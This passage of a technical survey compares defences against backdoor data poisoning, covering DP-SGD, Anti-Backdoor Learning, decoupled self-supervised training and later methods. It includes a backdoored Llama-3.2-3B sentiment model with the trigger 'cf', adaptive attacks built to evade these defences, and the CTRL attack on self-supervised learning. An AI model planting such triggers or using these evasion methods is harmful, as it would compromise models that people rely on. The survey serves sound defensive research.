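Suppose the five images with long gradients in the example batch are correctly labelled photographs of an unusual bird. Their gradients are long because the network misclassifies the images, and point the same way because the images resemble each other. Clipping cuts their share of the update from 34% to 5%, just as it did for the poisoned images. In ordinary training, those long gradients let the network learn an uncommon pattern quickly.

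Du and colleagues cite earlier work showing that private models lose much more accuracy on under-represented classes and groups than on common ones, and say that their defence exploits the same effect. This is a serious problem when there are many poisoned examples, because noise strong enough to stop the model learning a backdoor from 2,500 examples will also stop it learning a kind of bird from only 50. Overall clean accuracy may barely fall, because the bird is also rare in the test set.

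The noise also makes common patterns harder to learn, especially late in training. Hong and colleagues note that gradients become shorter as a network learns, while DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise. For future work, they suggest matching the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, though this would give up the privacy guarantee.

### Pretrained models and tighter guarantees

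Private training loses much less accuracy when it starts from a pretrained model. Razmi and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker added a patch to images from one class and labelled them as another. When 10% of the first class was poisoned, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1% and reached a clean accuracy of 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for ordinary training. ALIBI, a related method that adds noise to the labels instead of the gradients, reached 89.53% while also keeping attack success at or below 1%. At a fixed privacy budget, the attacks became more successful as the number of poisoned images grew.

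In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights. They trained it to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts, updating only a small set of added weights. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". With 67 poisoned texts, DP-SGD cut attack success from 98.9% to 2.0% at ε = 1 and to 3.6% at ε = 8. With 673, the attack still succeeded about half the time. With 3,367, or 5% of the data, it succeeded at least 97% of the time at either ε.

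Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1, far less than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Starting from a pretrained model thus greatly reduced the accuracy lost to private training, but it did not stop the larger attack. Waheed and colleagues link this pattern to the weakening of the formal guarantee for larger groups. However, the measured protection was much stronger than the guarantee implies. The defence still worked against 67 examples at ε = 8, where the guarantee's factor is e^536.

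*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) can certify that an individual prediction stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to R training examples and also changes the test image by a limited amount. The method gets tighter bounds from DP-SGD by treating additions and removals separately and by using the full range of (ε, δ) pairs that describe a training run instead of a single pair. It also adds noise to the test image to cover changes to that image.

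With better accounting, the defender can prove more about a privately trained model, but the model is no more accurate. Calculating a certificate requires training many models, and certificates weaken with each additional epoch, so the main experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used only eight or ten epochs. A certificate also covers only limited changes to the test image, so a conspicuous backdoor patch can exceed that limit even when the number of poisoned training examples is within R.

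## Loss thresholds and unlearning: Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets a small group of suspicious examples, whereas DP-SGD limits every example's gradient in the same way. ABL finds the images that a network learns unusually fast, then trains the network to stop predicting their labels. The defender doesn't need clean examples or knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate.

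### Fast learning and a single target class

Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned, and tracked the average loss of the clean and poisoned images separately. In all nine, the poisoned loss fell faster during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs, while the clean loss was still falling steadily. The poisoned loss fell fastest for the most successful attacks, and in a separate test with BadNets it fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

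The rule "patch means bird" is much simpler than recognising real birds, which takes many clues. Zhu and colleagues link this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features such as colour or texture before complex ones. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily get around this by making the trigger harder to learn, because such a trigger either works less often or needs more poisoned images.

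Anti-Backdoor Learning also reports that the trigger usually leads to a single target class. The model then learns the same rule from every poisoned image, so making it unlearn that rule on a few of them may remove the rule for the rest.

Li and colleagues found that the simpler method of deleting the images with the lowest losses after, say, five epochs was ineffective. Even when the average loss of poisoned images is low, individual ones can have high losses and escape deletion. Those left may be enough for a backdoor, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too. ABL therefore widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images before it isolates any.

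### Isolation around a loss threshold

For the first 20 epochs, ABL replaces the ordinary loss with:

isolation loss = average of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

Here ℓ is the loss of one example and γ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.5. The sign is +1 when ℓ is above γ and −1 when it is below. Training therefore lowers high losses as usual but raises any loss that drops below 0.5, the point at which the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest losses (500 on CIFAR-10).

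As written, the formula should also push the losses of poisoned images back up to 0.5. Li and colleagues say that these losses stay low because they fall so quickly, but they don't explain this in detail. Cross-entropy probably contributes, because its gradient almost vanishes once the network is confident in the labelled class. If the network gives that class a probability p, the gradient at its output has size 1 − p. A clean image whose loss falls to 0.45 has a p of about 0.64 and a gradient of about 0.36. For a poisoned image whose loss has already fallen to 0.01, the gradient is only about 0.01.

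Setting the threshold γ to zero amounts to ordinary training, because losses are never negative. In a CIFAR-10 test with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, only 26% of the images isolated at this setting were poisoned, compared with 100% at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

Flooding, an existing technique for reducing overfitting, uses the loss |ℓ − b| + b. This has the same gradient as the isolation loss when b equals γ and both are applied to the same ℓ. Li and colleagues found that flooding worked almost as well as their isolation loss.

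### Unlearning the isolated images

The later part of training uses a different loss:

unlearning loss = (average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%)

Minimising this difference keeps the loss low on most images while raising it on the isolated ones. Li and colleagues call the second part global gradient ascent because no threshold limits it. In their experiments, after isolation they trained normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, then unlearned for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

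The table follows three images through this schedule. The losses are illustrative and are calculated from the training set's labels, which label both trucks as birds.

| Point in training | Clean frog | Patched truck, isolated | Patched truck, not isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| After 2 epochs | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| After 20 epochs (isolation) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| After 80 epochs (normal training) | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
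| After 100 epochs (unlearning) | 0.06 | 7 | 6 |

A loss of 2.3 means the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. At a loss of 7, it gives "bird" a probability of about 0.1%. The truck that ABL didn't isolate also ends up with a high loss, because the network no longer treats the patch as evidence of a bird.

Raising the loss on "bird" doesn't teach the network to recognise the truck. Li and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, so it is unclear how often their networks recovered the true class.

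### Why 1% can be enough

ABL keeps the isolated images and uses them to counteract the remaining poisoned images. Deleting the 500 isolated images in the running example would still leave at least 2,000 poisoned images, far more than an attacker needs.

The unlearning loss subtracts the average loss on the 500 isolated images from the average loss on the other 49,500, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each of the others. The 2,000 remaining poisoned images make up about 4% of the larger group, so they reinforce the backdoor with a total weight of 0.04, while the isolated images work against it with a weight of 1. The weight reinforcing the backdoor rises to 0.49 when half the dataset is poisoned and to 0.70 when 70% is poisoned.

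This calculation assumes that all the isolated images are poisoned and that unlearning the trigger on one image carries over fully to the others. The second assumption is most plausible when every poisoned image has the same trigger and label. Li and colleagues tested ABL at very high poisoning rates while still isolating only 1% of the data. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
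|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan (fixed pattern) | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blended | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

At a 50% poisoning rate, all four attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, and ABL lowered clean accuracy by roughly two to five percentage points. At 70%, ABL largely failed against Blended and Dynamic, although Li and colleagues point out that nobody should train on a dataset that heavily poisoned.

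"Anti-Backdoor Learning" also tested isolating up to 20% of the data. Isolating more data reduced attack success further but lowered clean accuracy, because the network had to unlearn more clean images. Isolating less than 5% worked reasonably well.

### Results against ten attacks

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, with ten attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, ABL cut average attack success from 97.73% to 7.69% and raised average clean accuracy from 83.55% to 84.76%. The best of three rival defences, which repaired a backdoored network using a set of clean images, left attack success at 20.40%. On unpoisoned data, where every isolated image is clean, ABL reached 88.41% accuracy, compared with 89.12% for ordinary training.

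The small rise in clean accuracy on poisoned data may come from data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or partly covering training images), which usually improves accuracy. Li and colleagues used it during ABL's 60 epochs of normal training but left it out when training the undefended networks because it weakens backdoors. It may therefore also explain part of the fall in attack success.

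ABL left attack success below 6% for seven of the ten attacks. The exceptions were Blended (16.23%), Dynamic (18.46%) and a composite attack (29.81%), whose trigger combines ordinary image features. Li and colleagues suspect that Blended is difficult because its trigger mixes with the background and looks like a natural artefact. They say the same of an attack that adds a wave pattern to the image, but ABL reduced that attack's success to 0.09% on CIFAR-10, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

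### What gradient ascent adds

Li and colleagues also compared methods of using the isolated images, again with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. The table lists the attack success rate after applying some of these methods.

| Treatment of the isolated images | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle their labels | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 21.26% | 100% |
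| Discard them and fine-tune all layers | 99.12% | 100% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 100% |
| ABL | 3.04% | 3.04% |

The ABL figures are identical in both columns and match the main experiment, which isolated 1%, so they probably come from a single run.

Isolating 20% of the training images sets aside 10,000, twice the number poisoned. Retraining without them worked fairly well and gave almost the same clean accuracy as ABL, 86.02% against 86.11%. Isolating 1% leaves at least 4,500 poisoned images in the data, and none of the ten alternatives that Li and colleagues tried brought attack success below 99.9%. Gradient ascent is therefore most useful when the defender can confidently identify only a small share of the poisoned images.

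Raising a loss through gradient ascent doesn't reverse the training that lowered it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning in language models, warns that ascent may redistribute what a model has learned instead of removing it. Ascent without limits can also damage the model's general performance, a risk that ABL reduces by using a very low learning rate.

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) use gradient ascent more selectively, applying it to an isolated image only while the network still predicts the attacker's label. In the example above, ascent on the patched truck would stop once the network no longer classified it as a bird, well before its loss reached 7.

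### Poison that networks learn slowly

ABL depends on the network learning the backdoor before it learns the clean task. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, argue that an attacker can evade ABL with poisoned data that networks learn slowly. In their example, the false label depends on the image's original class. The network must recognise that class before it can give the attacker's label, so it can't learn the backdoor much sooner than the clean task. The attack also has no single target class for unlearning to exploit. On a traffic-sign dataset, it succeeded 93.93% of the time against ABL, compared with 97.40% without a defence.

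Changing the network could also make ABL fail. Against a patch attack with one target class on CIFAR-10, attack success after ABL was 1.66% with ResNet-18 but 100% with VGG16. Wang and colleagues suggest the reason is that some networks don't learn the trigger quickly enough. Across all their experiments with planted backdoors, ABL reduced average attack success only from 93.34% to 68.60%. They were proposing a rival method and used ABL's default settings throughout.

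Tuning may make ABL more effective against this kind of attack. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against an attack that shifts every class to the next one, and report using the best settings they found. Attack success fell from 89.6% to 2.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 86.3%.

Wu and colleagues measured the losses and found that networks usually do learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, especially with strong triggers and high poisoning rates. With BadNets, however, the loss on poisoned training images sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, even though the backdoor worked well on test images. They suspect that random cropping sometimes removed the small patch during training, which would leave an ordinary truck labelled "bird", a hard example for the network to learn.

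The signal can also disappear abruptly as the poisoning rate falls. In one test of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the 500 isolated images were all poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but all clean when it was 5%. At 5%, ABL would unlearn correct labels and leave the backdoor in place.

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly describes low loss as a reliable sign of strong attacks but not of weak ones, such as those with small triggers or few poisoned samples. But ABL can still work at a low poisoning rate. When Li and colleagues poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, it kept the success rates of all six attacks they tested at or below 13.36%.

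ABL also performed poorly on pretrained language models. In *Setting the Trap* (2023), fewer than 20% of the examples ABL isolated were poisoned, even after a search over thresholds and isolation epochs. A pretrained model may learn the clean task so quickly that loss no longer separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

Li and colleagues recognised that an adaptive attack might keep the losses on poisoned images high, but they knew of no way to do this without controlling training. Gao and colleagues later tested an attack that altered only the data and was designed to make the losses on poisoned and clean images fall at similar rates. Against ABL, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time at the weakest of four trigger strengths and more than 99% of the time at the other three.

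### Clean images isolated by mistake

ABL may unlearn useful clean images while removing a backdoor. Gao and colleagues report that this happened with WaNet and with Refool, whose trigger resembles a reflection. On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 2% or less, but clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.1% for WaNet and from 93.8% to 82.7% for Refool. For BadNets, clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

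Chen, Wu and Zhou point out that some classes naturally have lower losses than others, so the 500 images with the lowest losses may include many easy clean ones. Some poisoned images also keep high losses and are not isolated. Their method therefore uses the losses only as a starting point. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists it among several refinements of ABL.

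It treats the 1% of images with the lowest losses as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest losses as probably clean. It then looks for the parts of the network that respond most differently to the two groups and uses their activations to divide the whole dataset. It adds the images judged clean to the clean group and repeats the process eight times. On CIFAR-10, this found 99.95% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

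Such accuracy matters more for methods that train only on the images they judge clean. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), another successor to ABL, reports that fewer than five poisoned images in the clean group noticeably increased attack success. Its defence therefore starts with a smaller, safer clean group and gradually adds images from the suspect group.

### Choosing the threshold

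Li and colleagues used γ = 0.5 in all their main experiments and found that isolation was not sensitive to the exact value. Gao and colleagues got very different results. They tried six thresholds from 0 to 0.5 for each attack, and the table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 for three of them.

| Attack | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 2.1% | 1.6% | 99.9% |
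| WaNet | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Refool | 99.7% | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Clean-label | 1.3% | 14.4% | 12.5% |

At the default threshold, five of the six attacks almost always succeeded. Ordinary training (γ = 0) worked best against four of them, although Li and colleagues had found that it isolated mostly clean images.

The two groups used different networks and poisoning rates, and Gao and colleagues unlearned for five epochs instead of 20. These differences may not explain everything, because Wang and colleagues' 1.66% result against a patch attack also came from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with default settings. Wu and colleagues varied one of ABL's settings against BadNets and Blended and found that it had little effect.

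Gao and colleagues chose the best threshold by measuring attack success, which a real defender can't do, so their tuned results probably overstate how well ABL would work in practice. Even with this advantage, ABL did poorly on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. The six attacks succeeded 50.3% of the time on average, and one of them, Blended, succeeded 96.7% of the time.

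## Learning features without labels: decoupled training and its successors

A backdoor links a trigger to a label, so a network trained without labels cannot learn that link. Huang and colleagues built the decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) on this idea. It first learns representations from the images alone, then trains a small classifier on them with all the labels, and finally fine-tunes the whole network while ignoring the labels that look least reliable. Like ABL, it needs no clean examples.

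### Matching two views of one image

DBD learns its representations with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. For each image in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies, called views, by randomly cropping, resizing and flipping the image, distorting its colours and blurring it. Training then pulls the representations of the two views together and pushes those of different images apart, which is known as contrastive learning. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the representations of two views of the same image, the loss for view i is:

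loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

The sum covers every view in the batch except i itself. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a batch has four images, which give eight views, and τ is 0.5. If every pair of views has a similarity of 0.2, the loss for each view is log 7, about 1.95. If training raises the similarity of matching views to 0.9 and lowers all the others to 0, the loss falls to 0.69.

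In a poisoned image of a truck labelled "bird", the patch is in a corner, so a random crop often removes it. One view might show the cab and the patch, and the other the cab and a wheel. A network that represented the first view mainly by its patch would give the two views different representations, and the loss would be high. Features of the truck work better because they appear in both views. Even when both views contain the patch, it distinguishes the image only from unpatched ones, and at a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 512 (the size Huang and colleagues used) contains about 25 other patched images.

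Trucks share wheels, cabs and outlines, so a network that relies on these features gives them similar representations, even though the loss pushes different trucks apart. The patched truck ends up among the other trucks. Its false label has no effect because the loss doesn't use labels.

Huang and colleagues plotted the representations of images poisoned by BadNets and by Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. After SimCLR, the BadNets images lay near their true classes, while the clean-label images were scattered over several areas, even though they all belong to the target class. Huang and colleagues attribute the scattering to the distortion that the attacker adds before the patch, which makes the images look like other classes to a network. That explanation wouldn't apply to a clean-label attack without such distortion.

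### A classifier on frozen features

DBD next freezes the representations and trains only the final layers, using all 50,000 labels. In the running example, the 2,500 patched images come from nine classes, so about 278 of the 5,000 trucks have the label "bird". If the representations contain no trace of the patch, the classifier can't separate these trucks from the rest, and it minimises its loss by giving every truck a probability of about 94% for "truck" and 6% for "bird". The cross-entropy loss is then about 0.06 for a correctly labelled truck and 2.9 for a patched one, whereas in ABL the poisoned images have the lowest losses.

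To widen this gap, DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss for data with wrong labels. It adds a term in which the prediction and the label swap roles:

symmetric loss = 0.1 × (−log p) + A × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The label gives every other class a probability of zero, so the positive constant A replaces −log 0. Ordinary cross-entropy has its largest gradient when p is close to zero, where the gradient of the added term is almost zero. Samples with wrong labels therefore influence the classifier less, and their losses stay high.

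DBD then keeps the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest losses. On CIFAR-10, these 25,000 images included 8 of the 2,500 BadNets images, 6 of the Blended images, 38 of the WaNet images and 13 of 1,250 clean-label images. Spectral signatures, with its bound set at 1,000, kept 35,000 images, including 1,186 BadNets images.

### Fine-tuning with half the labels

The images that lose their labels stay in the training set. DBD fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which means that it learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. MixMatch uses the network's own predictions to guess a label for each unlabelled image, then blends pairs of images and their labels. It minimises:

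loss = cross-entropy on labelled images + λ × squared error against guessed labels on unlabelled images

Huang and colleagues set λ to 15 on CIFAR-10 and reselected the credible half after every epoch. Once the patched truck has lost its "bird" label, the network will probably predict "truck", because the image's representation lies near those of other trucks. Training on this prediction works against the backdoor by teaching the network to classify patched trucks as trucks.

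The table shows the main results. The poisoning rate was 2.5% for the clean-label attack and 5% for the others.

| Dataset and attack | No defence: clean accuracy | No defence: attack success | DBD: clean accuracy | DBD: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92% | 100% | 92.41% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.14% | 98.25% | 92.18% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29% | 98.64% | 91.20% | 0.39% |
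| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 94.82% | 99.19% | 91.45% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23% | 90.49% | 80.99% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 82.07% | 95.57% | 81.63% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98% | 96.22% | 82.05% | 0.33% |

DBD reduced clean accuracy by about two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the ImageNet subset, whereas DP-SGD reduced it by tens of points in the same experiments. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods, made little difference. Moving or resizing the BadNets patch also made little difference.

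### Which stage does the work

Huang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the defence on CIFAR-10.

| Version | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD with features from supervised training | 93.66% | 100% | 93.47% | 99.93% |
| Frozen self-supervised features, cross-entropy | 82.25% | 5.20% | 81.85% | 12.19% |
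| Frozen self-supervised features, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34% | 5.12% | 82.30% | 6.24% |
| As above, then final layers tuned on the credible half | 78.94% | 4.02% | 78.78% | 3.70% |
| Full DBD | 92.41% | 0.96% | 92.18% | 1.73% |

The later stages are useless with supervised features, because the network has already learned the patch and the poisoned images have low losses. Self-supervised features alone reduce the success rate of the BadNets attack to about 5%, and ordinary errors could account for about two percentage points of that.

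Freezing the features reduces clean accuracy to about 82%, and discarding the suspect half of the training images lowers it further, to 79%. The semi-supervised stage recovers most of the loss because it adjusts the whole network and still learns from the images whose labels it ignores.

### An adaptive attack and two retests

Huang and colleagues designed an attack against their own defence, DBD. They gave the attacker the full clean dataset and the network's design, and let the trigger cover the entire image. The attacker trained a network with self-supervised learning, then adjusted the trigger so that the network's features for poisoned images would lie close together and far from the centre of every class. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time with DBD. Huang and colleagues think the trigger suited only the attacker's copy of the network and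 lost its effect when the defender trained a new network from different random weights.

This test covered one attack strategy, in which the triggered images form a separate cluster. An attacker could instead try to place them among the images of the target class.

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), who proposed a rival defence in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, found DBD much less reliable. They tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Six of the attacks, including BadNets, succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, and the seventh succeeded 75.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues had reported that DBD still worked at a poisoning rate of 20%.

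Chen and colleagues suspect that symmetric cross-entropy failed to separate the poisoned images. Another of their experiments supports this for BadNets. When they trained a classifier on SimCLR features with all the poisoned labels and skipped the later stages, BadNets succeeded only 2.6% of the time, so the features were probably sound and the backdoor was probably introduced later. But two versions of Blended and an attack that adds a wave pattern already succeeded at least 99% of the time at this stage. All three triggers cover the whole image, so cropping can't remove them. Huang and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 12% for Blended at the same stage, with a faint trigger and half the poisoning rate.

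Gao and colleagues confirmed DBD's good results for five of six attacks on CIFAR-10, but the input-aware attack succeeded 100% of the time. The Blended attack also succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on traffic signs and on an ImageNet subset. Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the stage that trains the classifier on all the poisoned labels. Nearly all the attack success rates against DBD in these retests are close to 0% or 100%. One likely reason is that once enough poisoned images enter the credible half, the last stage trains the whole network on their false labels.

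### Sensitivity to image transformations

DBD's successors mainly change how the defender decides which labels to trust. Chen and colleagues do this before learning the final representations. They briefly train an ordinary network on the poisoned data, so that it learns the backdoor, then transform every image by rotating and shifting it, and measure how far its representation moves:

sensitivity of x = ‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖²

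where f gives the representation and t(x) is the transformed image. In a backdoored network, the patch dominates the representation of a patched truck. Rotation changes the patch enough to weaken its effect, so the representation moves from the poisoned cluster to somewhere near the other trucks. An ordinary truck moves much less.

The defender treats the least sensitive 20% of the images as clean and the most sensitive 5% as poisoned, and leaves the rest undecided. This requires no trusted data. The defender then trains the network on all the images with contrastive learning, and also trains it to give similar representations to images in the clean group that share a label. Finally, the classifier learns the labels of the clean group and, with a very small weight, unlearns those of the poisoned group.

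Using some of the labels recovers much of the accuracy that purely self-supervised features lose. On CIFAR-10, with the same final classifier loss, features learned without labels gave a clean accuracy of 83% to 86%. Features learned with every label gave 93% to 95%, but two clean-label attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time. Features learned with only the clean group's labels gave 89% to 94%, and no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time.

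Chen and colleagues also offer a version that repairs the first network instead of training a new one. It alternates between unlearning the poisoned group and relearning the clean group. Across the seven attacks, it had an average attack success rate of 0.31% and a clean accuracy of 92.42%, compared with 25.75% and 80.21% for ABL.

The 20% and 5% shares are fixed, so on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 the method would still mark 2,500 clean images as poisoned. Some triggers also survive rotation, which is a more serious weakness. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports that the method found every image poisoned by BadNets but only 29% of those poisoned by Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack, both at a poisoning rate of 5%.

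### Adaptive splitting from a few trusted images

Gao and colleagues drop the self-supervised stage. Their adaptively splitting dataset-based defence (ASD) starts with a clean pool of ten trusted images per class (100 in total for CIFAR-10) and puts the whole training set in a suspect pool. It trains with MixMatch throughout, using labels only from the clean pool.

The clean pool grows in three phases. In the first, ASD gradually adds the images with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy, taking the same number from each class to keep the small pool balanced. In the second, once the network is reasonably accurate, ASD fills the pool with the 50% of images that have the lowest losses, whatever their class.

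At this point most clean images have losses near zero, but an unusual photograph of a bird may still have a loss as high as that of a patched truck. To separate the two, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network, trains it on all the labels for one epoch and measures how much each image's loss falls. The patched truck's loss drops almost to zero because the link between the patch and the label "bird" is easy to learn, while the unusual bird's loss drops much less. ASD adds the images with the smallest drops to the clean pool, then discards the copy so that its backdoor never enters the real network.

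Without this last phase, clean accuracy was only about 80% in tests on CIFAR-10. With it, ASD averaged 93.3% clean accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate across six attacks, compared with 91.5% and 17.0% for DBD. DBD's average attack success rate was high almost entirely because it failed against the input-aware attack.

The trusted images can include a few poisoned ones. In one test, with up to three poisoned images among them, all four attacks had success rates below 5%. With four poisoned images, Blended and the clean-label attack succeeded about 99% of the time, while BadNets and WaNet still failed. A defender with no trusted CIFAR-10 images can start from 100 ImageNet images instead, which gave clean accuracy of at least 92.1% and attack success of at most 3.5%.

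Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that ASD compares loss drops. The attacker adjusted the trigger on a clean network to make the gradients of poisoned images small, so that their losses would fall slowly. ASD held attack success to 1.4%. As with DBD's adaptive test, the trigger probably didn't transfer well from the attacker's network to the defender's.

### Prototypes from the same number of trusted images

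ASD's last phase still assumes that networks learn poisoned images faster than difficult clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning* challenges this assumption with cover samples, images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If some truck images with a trigger patch are labelled "truck" and others "bird", the network gets conflicting evidence about the patch and learns the backdoor more slowly. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks use cover samples.

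The prototype-guided defence (PGRL) also needs ten trusted images per class. It averages each class's image representations into a prototype, then repeats two checks as the network learns.

One check finds the prototype nearest to each training image and uses the image only if that prototype's class matches its label. A patched truck labelled "bird" is therefore excluded if it lies nearest to the "truck" prototype. PGRL also requires the assignments to be spread roughly evenly over the classes, because a network early in training might otherwise assign every image to one class.

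This check fails if the network has already learned the patch and moved patched trucks towards the "bird" prototype. The other check therefore measures how close each image is to the trusted images of its labelled class. The closest 90% of the training set gets a weight of 1 in the loss, and the rest get lower weights, down to −1. A negative weight makes the network unlearn the image's label, but only while the network still predicts that label.

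Each check finds poisoned images that the other mostly misses. On its own, the prototype check found 98% of the poisoned images in the adaptive blended attack at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 1% of those in BadNets. The distance check found 98% of the BadNets images, but only 7% of the adaptive blended ones at a 0.3% poisoning rate.

The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each of four defences flagged. The frequency attack is a clean-label attack that strengthens a few spatial frequencies in images of the target class.

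| Defence | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 0.3% | Adaptive blended, 5% | Adaptive blended, 0.3% | Frequency, 5% | Frequency, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 30% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 29% | 21% | 30% | 91% |
| ASD | 100% | 12% | 39% | 33% | 91% | 62% |
| PGRL | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

DBD and ASD also set aside about half of the clean images, so catching 50% of the poisoned images is no better than chance. The sensitivity method's 91% also means little, because it wrongly flagged 80% of the clean images in that test. PGRL wrongly flagged 2% or 3% of the clean images. In all six cases, PGRL's final network had clean accuracy above 91% and an attack success rate below 2%.

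These comparisons come from PGRL's developers, who also report that an attacker with full knowledge of the method defeated it. They say this attacker's trigger works on many networks, which makes it more like an adversarial example (an input altered to fool a network, even one without a backdoor). They consider such complete knowledge a very strong assumption. However, adaptive attackers in the DBD and ASD tests also had considerable knowledge, and they failed.

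### Poisoning the self-supervised stage

DBD depends on self-supervised features being safe. Huang and colleagues knew of attacks on self-supervised learning but excluded them because, they argued, such attacks require control over more than the training data. However, one attack they cite, from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), requires only adding a patch to a small share of the unlabelled images. The backdoored models then misclassified many patched images as the target category.

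A patch is a poor trigger for this purpose because cropping often removes it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack that strengthens two spatial frequencies in an image's colour channels. This creates a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. The attacker adds the pattern only to images of the target class, such as birds, and doesn't change any labels.

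To explain why this works, Li and colleagues assume that the representation of a triggered bird is a mixture of the bird x and the trigger r:

f(bird with trigger) = (1 − a) f(x) + a f(r)

where a is the trigger's share. Contrastive learning raises the similarity between two views of this image. If x′ and r′ are the bird and the trigger in the other view, the similarity is:

(1 − a)² f(x)·f(x′) + a² f(r)·f(r′) + a(1 − a) [f(x)·f(r′) + f(r)·f(x′)]

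The first term matches bird with bird, and the second matches trigger with trigger. The last term grows when the bird and the trigger have similar representations, so training moves the trigger's representation towards those of birds. If the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of a truck, the trigger shifts the truck's representation towards birds too. A classifier may then classify the truck as a bird, even if it was trained entirely on correct labels.

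In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 85.3% of the time against SimCLR, 61.9% against BYOL and 74.9% against SimSiam. A patch in a random position succeeded 33.2% of the time against SimCLR. A patch in a fixed corner succeeded 10.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes, which fits Huang and colleagues' results for BadNets. Strengthening the pattern at test time raised CTRL's success rate to 99%.

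Fine-tuning the whole network afterwards, as DBD does in its last stage, helped only a little. In one comparison, CTRL's success rate was 86.3% when the defender trained only the classifier and 71.7% with full fine-tuning.

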